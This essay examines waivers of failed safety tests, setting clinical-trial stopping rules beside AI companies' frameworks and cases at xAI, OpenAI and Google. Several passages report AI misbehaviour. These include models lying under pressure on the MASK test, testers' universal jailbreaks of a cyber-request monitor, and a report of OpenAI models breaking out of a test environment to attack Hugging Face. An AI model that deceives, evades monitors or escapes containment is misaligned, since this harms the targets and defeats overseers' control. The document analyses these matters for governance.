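# Waiving a Failed Safety Test: Who Decides and How the Decision Is Recorded

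## What a release gate is, and the ways past one

A release gate is a test or review that a product must pass before its makers release it or put it to wider use. Drug companies run clinical trials before they may sell a drug, space agencies review a spacecraft before they launch it, and software teams run automated checks before new code reaches customers. Child Welfare Digital Services' *Quality Gate (QG)*, a glossary entry from a Californian state IT project, states that a project may enter its next phase only once it meets criteria set beforehand. Such a criterion is the gate's pass mark, the result that separates passing from failing.

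Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate of this kind for a marketing assistant that runs on language models. Each new build goes through a set of test scenarios, which grew from 59 to 133 during the study, and software turns the answers into five scores, each with a pass mark. The pass mark for safety is 95% of the safety tests. A build that reaches all five marks goes ahead. A build that scores below 70% of any pass mark goes back at once, and engineers review the rest by hand. For safety, the range for review runs from 66.5% to 95%, so a build that failed three in ten safety tests could still be released after engineers reviewed it.

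### Hard gates, advisory gates and waivers

Failing a hard gate blocks release under the written rules, while failing an advisory gate only informs a decision-maker, who can still approve the release. Software engineers have had to define this distinction exactly because a machine enforces it. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, the manual page for a tool that checks software changes against a company's rules, lists three settings. Under "advisory", a failed check only produces a warning. Under "soft mandatory", it blocks the change until someone with the right privileges overrides it, and that person cannot later deny the override. Under "hard mandatory", nobody can override the check, and the only way past it is to delete the rule.

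An operator chooses the enforcement level when installing the rule, and the rule's text doesn't record the choice. The same rule can therefore block a release with no exceptions at one company and only produce a warning at another. Anyone who reads a company's safety rules needs to look for the enforcement level separately from the test.

In a waiver, someone with authority decides to go ahead even though the product failed or skipped a gate. An override is any act of overruling a gate or the advice of the people who run it, with or without a written waiver. Quality managers call a waiver a "concession". According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Concession* entry, which reproduces the international standard's definition, a concession normally covers a limited quantity or period and a specific use.

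Residual risk is the risk left after all safeguards are in place. Risk acceptance is a named person's or body's decision to bear a stated residual risk. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010) separates that decision from approval of the waiver. A safety official approves the request, which means only that it falls within policy. This approval does not allow the work to start. A manager then accepts the risk and takes responsibility for the outcome. The separation stops a manager from citing the safety office's approval as if it settled whether the risk was worth taking.

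### Safety frameworks and their two kinds of test

AI companies set out their gates in safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing for dangerous capabilities and deciding on release. The first appeared in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, and nine of those frameworks included conditions for halting a deployment. A Californian law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

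Most frameworks center on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will apply stronger safeguards. This requires two tests, and people often confuse their results.

The capability test measures what the model can do without safeguards, and the safeguard test measures whether the safeguards stop people from using that ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses capability tests to find out whether safeguards are necessary and simulated attacks to find out whether they are sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) follows the same order. In its hypothetical case, the developer has already confirmed that an AI assistant would give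 real help to an attacker if it had no safeguards, and must then show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a set level.

So a model that crosses a capability threshold has not, in the usual case, failed anything. In 2025 several companies announced that they could not rule out such a crossing, applied heavier safeguards and released their models. If the safeguards met the required standard, those companies followed their rules and waived nothing. A failed safeguard test is a different matter, because the "then" half of the commitment remains unmet. The normal sequence, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, lay it out, is to add protections, measure again and release only once the risk is acceptable. To release before that is an override. (The line is less clean where a company attaches the prohibition to the risk rating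 itself, as Meta did in version 1.1 of its framework: a "high" rating meant no release.)

It can be hard to establish that a company failed its own safeguard test, because many frameworks set no numerical threshold for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies, found that even the more detailed 2026 frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks, judged the commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median.

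### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company's new model has crossed a capability threshold, and the company's framework requires a safeguard that lets through no more than 1% of attack attempts. Testers make 2,000 attempts, and 42 succeed, which is more than the 20 allowed.

That is a rate of 2.1%. The 95% interval is about 1.6% to 2.8%, which is roughly the range of true rates consistent with the result. All of it is above 1%, so an unlucky sample is a poor explanation. The launch is six days away.

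### Five ways past the gate

The company can launch openly despite the failed test. An authorized executive signs a waiver recording that the safeguard failed at 2.1%, that the launch will proceed, and why. This creates a decision record, which lists what failed, who decided and why, who objected, and what conditions were attached to the launch.

The team can also reinterpret the result. Reviewers reread the 42 successful attacks and reclassify 22 as harmless. That leaves 20, which is exactly 1%, so the model passes. The reviewers may well be right, since graders make mistakes. But the team records a pass, and a later reader will notice the change only if the original count was kept beside the final one.

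Managers can also rule that the gate does not apply. They may say that the launch is a "preview" for existing customers and the pass mark covers only public releases, or that the model is so close to its predecessor that the old results will do. Some of these rulings are legitimate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, allows lighter checks for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an established one, provided that the company documents its evidence and reasoning. NASA is stricter. Whoever wants the ruling must first produce a documented, peer-reviewed analysis. The agency has also dropped its old category of "exception", so the request must now be for a waiver or a deviation (a waiver granted before the requirement is locked in). In its software handbook, NASA also asks projects to justify each "not applicable" marking so that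 an independent engineer can confirm it. Without rules like these, the only record of the decision may be a memo about scope or an empty row in a table of results.

A company can also change the rule, for example by raising the pass mark to 3% so that 2.1% passes. With a truly hard gate, such as the one in HashiCorp's tool, this is the only way to get through openly. The change produces a new version of the document, which outsiders can compare with the old one if the company publishes both. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Such a list shows that a rule changed and roughly when, but not whether an unwelcome result prompted the change. Companies have good reasons to revise new rules, and all twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates.

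The last way past a gate is the silent bypass, in which nobody runs the test, or somebody launches despite the result and writes nothing down. The only trace is a gap that someone has to look for, such as a launch date with no test report before it. A well-designed gate can record some of these gaps. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for AI systems that answer questions from a company's documents, in which missing evidence can lead to "not evaluable" or a manual review but never to a pass. This helps only where a gate exists, and a gate at the public launch does not cover internal use that began earlier. AI companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases.

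Of the five ways past a gate, only a signed waiver is sure to be recorded as a waiver. A count of waivers therefore understates overrides, and it doesn't show by how much. A company that reports no waivers may never have overruled a gate, or it may have done so every quarter by reinterpreting test results and rewriting the rules.

### Whether to allow waivers at all

The main argument for allowing waivers is that tests are wrong fairly often, and in both directions. Zeloni and colleagues simulated their gate on new versions of a system whose true quality they had set, using between 20 and 200 test cases. When the new version was no different from the old, the stricter of their two settings still held back between 24% and 49% of versions. When the new version was five percentage points worse, the gate let through between 22% and 35%. The grader can also be faulty. In a separate experiment,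 a cheap AI model that graded answers for faithfulness to their sources did little better than chance, though its output was tidy and its explanations plausible throughout. If nobody can overrule a gate, each false alarm blocks a release until someone repeats the test or rewrites the rule.

Delay can also be dangerous. If a new version closes a security hole, customers keep running the vulnerable one until the release. NASA addresses this with a "real-time" waiver for urgent work. When a request is meant to avoid an operational constraint, officials must weigh the risk of that constraint against the risk of granting the request. The waiver covers only the immediate operation and lasts for a set time.

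A more practical argument against banning waivers is that a ban closes the only route past the gate that is sure to produce a signed record. The other four routes stay open, and people will still want to meet the launch date.

However, people set a pass mark early because they expect to judge badly later, when they have a result and a launch is six days away. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that, for capability thresholds, disagreement while a team designs a test does far less damage than disagreement over the final result. A waiver reopens the argument after the result is known.

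Tests can be wrong, but that doesn't strengthen the case for overruling one either. In the same simulation, with 100 test cases, the gate held back 70% of the worse versions, 30% of the unchanged ones and 4% of the improved ones. If the three kinds were equally common, about two in three of the versions held back would be worse, so assuming that the test was wrong would usually be a mistake. In the invented example, sampling error is an even weaker reason to doubt the result, because the whole interval lies above the pass mark. The graders might have misjudged particular attacks, but someone can check that in six days.

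The arguments against waivers are strongest for the most serious failures, and some organisations do not allow those failures to be waived. Zeloni and colleagues built a gate with a fixed list of critical failures, including leaked personal data, that block a release even if someone has mistakenly set the check to "observe only". NASA officials can waive many of the agency's own requirements, but they cannot waive federal, state or local regulations unless the authority that imposed the regulations has given them that power.

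## Set the pass mark before the result is known

Medical statisticians have worked since the 1950s on how to fix a pass mark before anyone sees the result. A clinical trial can collect results for years, and waiting until the end could keep patients on the old treatment from getting a clearly better drug or leave others taking a harmful one. Researchers therefore schedule interim analyses of the results so far, and an independent data monitoring committee reviews them and advises the trial's sponsor on whether to stop. Each analysis also gives people who hope the drug works another chance to find a result that seems to show it does.

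### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers usually call a trial a success if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug did nothing. So a trial of a useless drug has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect, provided that researchers analyse the data only once. If they look five times at even intervals and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance is about 14%. With ten looks it is 19%, according to a simulation of 10,000 trials in the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that McPherson, a statistician, published nearly the same figure that year.

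*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of a treatment with no effect. With 142 patients in each group, the difference was not significant. One more patient in each group made it significant, with 45 successes against 29 and a p-value of 0.042. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were about two and a half times as large and the p-value was 0.212. A team that had stopped at 143 patients per group would have reported an effect that did not exist.

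Five separate trials of a useless drug would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Five looks at one trial would do so less often because each look reuses all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

### Stopping boundaries

Statisticians deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, and they decide how much stronger before the trial starts. The resulting list of thresholds is a stopping boundary. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-values for the best-known boundaries, for five evenly spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%:

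| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Final look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's boundary makes it fairly easy to stop a trial early but harder to pass the final analysis. A trial that finishes with a p-value of 0.03 has failed, although it would have succeeded if nobody had looked at the results before the end, and many clinicians find that hard to accept. The trial may also need more patients, up to 200 instead of 168 in the chapter's worked example.

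The Haybittle–Peto boundary requires overwhelming evidence to stop a trial at any look before the last. The early looks therefore add so little to the chance of a false positive that the final threshold can stay at 0.05, though the overall false-positive rate is then approximately 5% rather than exactly 5%.

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts out extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, express it through the test statistic, which measures the difference between the groups in standard errors. At look $k$ of five, the statistic must reach

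$$2.04 \times \sqrt{5/k}$$

which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. A trial with no interim looks would need 1.96, so the early looks cost very little at the end. The strictness at the start makes sense because early results are the least reliable: there are few of them, and the first patients to enroll may differ from later ones.

### Alpha spending

To use Pocock's or O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries, statisticians must know the number of looks in advance. This caused trouble in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo. The monitoring board planned seven looks with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. The result came close to the boundary at the fifth look and crossed it at the sixth, with a statistic of 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23. The board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the board had met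 on calendar dates, so the number of new deaths between looks was uneven. They also asked what would have happened if the board had added a meeting between the fifth and sixth looks. The board could not answer that from its boundary, which was calculated for exactly seven looks with equal numbers of new deaths between them.

Lan and DeMets solved this by treating the 5% as a budget, which statisticians call alpha. Before the trial, the statisticians choose a spending function, $\alpha(t)$, which states how much of the budget the trial may have used once a fraction $t$ of the planned data is in. It starts at 0 and reaches 0.05 when all the data are in. At each look, they calculate the threshold that brings the total chance of a false alarm so far up to $\alpha(t)$ and no higher. One such function behaves much like the O'Brien–Fleming boundary:

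$$\alpha(t) = 2 - 2\Phi\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halfway through the trial, this function has released only 0.56 of the 5 percentage points, while a Pocock-like function, $0.05 \ln(1 + (e-1)t)$, has released 3.1. The board can now add or move a look, because an extra look can use only the small amount released since the previous look.

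A board could abuse this freedom by scheduling extra looks whenever the result approaches the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that this does little harm with the usual functions, even if the board more than doubles the number of looks after seeing a strong trend. With a badly chosen function, someone who tried hard to cheat could double the false-alarm rate.

### How far a committee may depart from the rule

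The board did not have to stop the heart trial when it crossed its boundary. Members discussed whether to stop at length, because stopping would leave open whether propranolol still helped after five years or more, and decided that the results had to be made public. DeMets and Lan warn against treating boundaries as absolute rules, and Ciolino and colleagues advise that interim results should generally not bind the committee. A boundary covers one outcome, such as deaths, but a committee must also consider side effects, how reliably doctors recorded the outcomes and whether patients took the drug.

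This freedom allows the committee to delay a claim of success, but not to replace a missing pass. Continuing a trial after the result has crossed the boundary does not add to the risk of a false alarm, but a sponsor does add to that risk if it claims success when the result has never crossed the boundary.

Whether a rule is binding matters most for futility rules, which call for stopping a trial that is unlikely to succeed. With a non-binding rule, statisticians calculate the thresholds for success as if the rule did not exist, so the committee can ignore it without exceeding the 5% limit on false alarms. With a binding rule, they set easier thresholds because they count on futility stops to prevent some false alarms. If the committee then continues a trial that it should have stopped, the 5% limit no longer holds. SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke, had a non-binding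 rule and stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends non-binding futility rules. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, prepared the draft. It asks sponsors to describe the expected rule before the trial in every case. If the statistical method allows departures from the rule, the plan should say so and outline the factors that might justify one. If the method doesn't allow them, the protocol should explain why everyone must follow the rule. In the draft's example, a trial will choose between two doses at an interim look. The plan is to pick the more effective dose, but a good plan, written before anyone has seen the data, also allows for the possibility that the doses may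 show similar benefits and the higher one an unexpected safety problem.

Readers can check some of this afterwards. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that researchers explain their interim analyses and stopping rules in the published report.

### Retesting a release

A release team that keeps testing new versions until one passes has a similar but worse problem. Here the error is passing an unsafe version. Suppose each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the team tests ten of them independently. The chance that all ten fail is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. That is twice the figure for ten looks at a single trial, because independent tests share no data.

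In the invented example, the safeguard passes if no more than 20 of 2,000 attacks succeed. A version that really lets through 1.45% of attacks is not good enough, but it has about a 5% chance of passing. If a company tried ten such versions, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass.

If the version that let through 2.1% of attempts has a true rate of 2.1%, it would almost never meet the 1% pass mark in a test of 2,000 attempts. In a test of 200 attempts, where the same pass mark allows two successes, it would pass 21% of the time. The chance of at least one pass is about even with three of these smaller tests and 90% with ten. A retest rule therefore has to fix the sample size, or at least forbid a retest smaller than the original.

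It also has to fix the number of attempts. To keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 5%, a company can allow a chance of about 2.5% on each of two attempts, but only 0.51% on each of ten. With ten attempts, the testers must therefore allow fewer successful attacks or run much larger tests. The company could also divide the 5% unevenly between attempts, as trial statisticians do. Engineers can still test as often as they like during development, as long as those runs don't count as attempts at the gate.

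The safeguard can change between test attempts, since improving it is the purpose of the delay. The pass mark, the graders' instructions and the way testers choose attacks should stay the same. The attacks should be new ones of the same kind, because engineers who have patched the safeguard against the 42 known attacks could pass a rerun of the old set without making it much stronger.

If nobody has changed the safeguard, a rerun tests the same version again, so testers should combine the results of both runs. Suppose 18 of 2,000 attacks succeed in the second run. That run would pass on its own, but adding the 42 successful attacks from the first run gives 60 out of 4,000, or 1.5%, which is still a failure.

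The 40% figure is an illustration, and a real team's risk could be lower because successive versions have much in common and testers often reuse attacks. Engineers who learn from each failure may well produce a version that deserves to pass. But even then, the passing score probably overstates how safe that version is. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated trials of a treatment whose true effect was 0.35, checking the results up to ten times in each trial. In the trials that found a significant effect, the average estimate was 0.53. A team that picks the version that passed also selects for luck.

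A team that checks a single version repeatedly as results arrive can use the trial boundaries unchanged. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* applied them to A/B tests, in which companies show two versions of a product to different users. In its simulations, checking the results four times without adjustment raised the false-alarm rate above 11%, and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries brought it back to about 5%. With one interim check, the maximum sample size grew by less than 4%.

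### Numbers, indicative numbers and arguments

A retest rule is useful only if there is a pass mark, and AI companies differ on whether to have one. Some set a number, while OpenAI combines an indicative number with wider judgement. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe.

A numerical pass mark is the easiest kind to check. When xAI sets a limit of 50% on dishonest answers in a test, anyone who has the limit and the score can see whether the model met it, though not whether 50% is a sensible limit. But a number ties the company to one test, which may measure the danger poorly or soon go out of date.

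Anthropic gave reasons like these when it dropped prespecified tests for dangerous capabilities in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The company also dropped a numerical safety margin because the science was too immature to determine how large it should be.

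These objections are serious, but they don't show that a company must stop setting the rule in advance. Trial statisticians answered a similar complaint about the timing of interim looks at the data by fixing the spending function instead of the schedule. An AI company could likewise let its staff replace an outdated test, as long as they choose the new test and its pass mark before running it on the model.

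Numbers can also depend on so much judgement that outsiders can't check them. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused much of the increase. To apply it, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

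OpenAI's thresholds resemble non-binding boundaries. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance, to flag models that may have a dangerous capability. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then reaches a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, which may include experts' attempts to draw out the capability. Staff also set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the panel asks whether it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

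This freedom prevents one faulty test from deciding the outcome, and OpenAI reports using it cautiously. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The company also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, which gives a later reviewer specific claims to check.

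But OpenAI's panel has more freedom than a trial committee, which cannot turn a missed threshold into a success. The panel can decide either way. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the soundness of the test methods as one example of what might influence the panel, and sets no limit on what else might. It also gives no figures for the indicative thresholds. Even if OpenAI published a threshold and a worse score, an outsider could not conclude that the company had broken its rule.

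Anthropic's "strong argument" standard leaves the most room for judgment. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument can cover dangers that nobody had a test for, and the developer must explain how its tests, safeguards and security fit together. A developer might be unable to make this argument even if its model passes every individual test.

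The weakness is that no particular result counts as a failure. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and wants outside bodies to judge the arguments. For its own risk reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic also does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry regardless of what rivals do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to requiring a strong argument and to delaying the model if necessary.

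The first version of the policy was easier to fail. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected that moving away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. That is true, but when the company revises a commitment, outsiders can at least compare the old version with the new one. If it accepts a weak argument, they may have nothing to compare unless an independent reviewer has seen the evidence and can publish a disagreement.

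Of these pass marks, only a number lets an outsider see that a model has failed without relying on someone's judgement. This works only if the company publishes the number before the test and the score afterwards. A company with a numerical pass mark can still use judgement if it limits that judgement as trial statisticians do. Its reviewers could hold back a model that met the number if other evidence worried them, but they could not pass a model that missed it. Releasing that model would require a waiver.

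## Decide whether the test was failed

Before anyone can ask for a waiver, someone has to decide that the product failed. Many overrides happen at this step, when people reinterpret a bad result or rule that the gate did not apply, so no one asks for a waiver.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company published a *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) that required a system to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before it could be deployed. MASK uses 1,000 questions to compare a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent answer but contradicts it under pressure.

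The framework is dated 20 August. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. On 1,000 questions, chance could shift that rate by about three percentage points either way, so the model failed by a clear margin, but xAI still released it.

The company's reason was that it built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". The card never mentions the limit, so a reader has to compare the two documents to find out that the model missed it.

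An earlier passage in the card weakens this defence. There xAI explains that it ran most of the tests it had run on Grok 4, its main model, because customers can use this model "as a general-purpose chat model". xAI then discounted the honesty result because it expected few people to chat with the model, even though the possibility of chat was its reason for running the test.

xAI's position has some merit. The testers ran MASK without the software that lets the model act as a coding agent, so the score measures the model's honesty as a chatbot and may not reflect its honesty in coding work. But in that case xAI needed a test of honesty in coding work, and the card doesn't report one. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts as an agent. Her article presents the findings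 of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

xAI also had a more open way to release the model. Its framework allows that "for a particular modality and/or type of release" the benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The company could have written that the model had failed, set out the benefits and released it under this clause, which would have been a waiver in all but name. (The clause also makes the pass mark softer than it looks, since it doesn't state who weighs the benefits or what they must write down.)

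The next model raised a different problem. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, gives four dishonesty rates for one model:

| Setting | No honesty instruction | With an instruction to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 47% | 21% |
| Reasoning off | 63% | 54% |

Customers can switch reasoning off to get faster answers, which xAI presents as a feature. With reasoning on, the model met the limit, but only by about what chance could explain. With reasoning off, it did not meet the limit, even when testers told it to be honest. One passage of the card lists that instruction among the safeguards in place, but another states that the deployed model has no such instruction. xAI advised developers who need truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

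The framework doesn't specify which setting counts. A company could reasonably test the most common setting or the worst one customers can select, but it has to choose before it sees four results, some above the limit and some below.

xAI (2025) kept the limit word for word in a new framework at the end of December. xAI (2026) dropped it. The June 2026 framework contains no figure for dishonesty and doesn't mention MASK, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". There were good reasons to replace the old rule. Lying under pressure is a doubtful guide to whether people could lose control of a model, and a limit of 50% was lax. But those are reasons to change the rule before the next release, and they don't turn 71.9% into a pass. Outsiders also can't repeat for newer models the comparison that exposed the failure of Grok Code Fast 1.

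### OpenAI and the meaning of a requirement

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first model to reach all three of the company's thresholds for cyberattack skills. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two danger levels, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote without that caveat that the model "hits" High.

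The dispute that followed was about what High requires. The *Preparedness Framework* has a table of risks and the safeguards against them. For High cybersecurity, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale. These protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

OpenAI did not claim to have met that standard. It was monitoring internal use, but only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". Instead, it said in a note in the card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording "is ambiguous". According to the note, the wording was meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.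 OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

Critics rejected this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which Californian law now obliges it to follow. The group argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy.

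The critics' reading fits the text better, because the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI relied on the words "in conjunction with", but these come from the risk column, where they help to explain how a model might escape the company's control. Long before the dispute, the April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called cybersecurity "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment".

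The best support for OpenAI's position is a second table in the framework, which calls for a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. If High cybersecurity always required misalignment safeguards, this rule would add little for cyber models. It would still matter for biology and AI self-improvement, because a High rating there doesn't by itself require those safeguards.

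OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, since a model that can't work alone for long is less able to carry out sabotage. But the framework already included "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that a safeguards report can make. OpenAI could have accepted the requirement and argued in a report that the model's limits made it safe, which would have required it to show its evidence.

That evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The other results were mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, which the card describes as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI chose the more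 cautious conclusion when it was uncertain about cyberattacks, but the less cautious one when it was uncertain about autonomy.

Gallagher points out that nobody outside the company could settle the question before the launch. Such disputes are likely if few of a framework's requirements are firm. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) had reached the conclusion in its title months earlier.

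The system card contains another decision about what counts as a failure. OpenAI hired testers to attack the monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests and look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a safeguard. In 1,375 hours they found six that worked on all six test prompts and 14 that worked on at least four. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that its testers' jailbreaks were "not blocking" and that it would fix them. That decision may well have been right, because the monitor is only one layer and an attacker who gets past it can still lose the account. But the card doesn't state how many jailbreaks would have blocked the launch, so a reader can't tell whether six was a failure.

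### The same dispute after the Hugging Face attack

The question of autonomy returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. In the same week, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

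Critics also asked whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached Critical, the higher danger level, at which OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought the models qualified but conceded that the words about severity left room for argument. Those words apply only to the first route. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the standard. It promised a technical report after its review.

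OpenAI handled its next model, Astra, differently. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The company had already begun to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it continued testing. (The same post said that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, had been rated High, but did not name the other model.) On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, more than three weeks after the company had begun acting as if it applied.

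The rule still left room for interpretation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a large training run still on hold, and other Astra work that continued because it met the new controls. This was not a complete halt, so whether it satisfied the framework depends on whether the new controls amount to the Critical standard that OpenAI had promised to specify first.

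### Google's Deep Think update

In Google's case, the company may have skipped a required test, or the test may not have been required. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

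The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these had shown the update to be safe for release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

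The inference is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it, and Gallagher's account comes from the group that made the complaint. Comparing the two scores also makes the effect of the update look larger than it is, because Deep Think uses more computing power on each question than Gemini 3 Pro does. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer.

Google's first answer has a separate weakness, because the rule, as Gallagher quotes it, is about performance. If the old model performed much better because it had more time to think, its performance still increased, and tests without the extra time could miss what it can now do. The second answer is better because the rule calls for new evaluations. But unless Google publishes the results, outsiders have to take its word that the model passed.

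### The Deepwater Horizon pressure test

In April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, got a much clearer test result than any of these companies had and explained it away within hours. They were about to leave a well they had drilled for BP and had to check that the cement at the bottom would keep out oil and gas. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, closes the well and watches the gauges. If the cement holds, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows.

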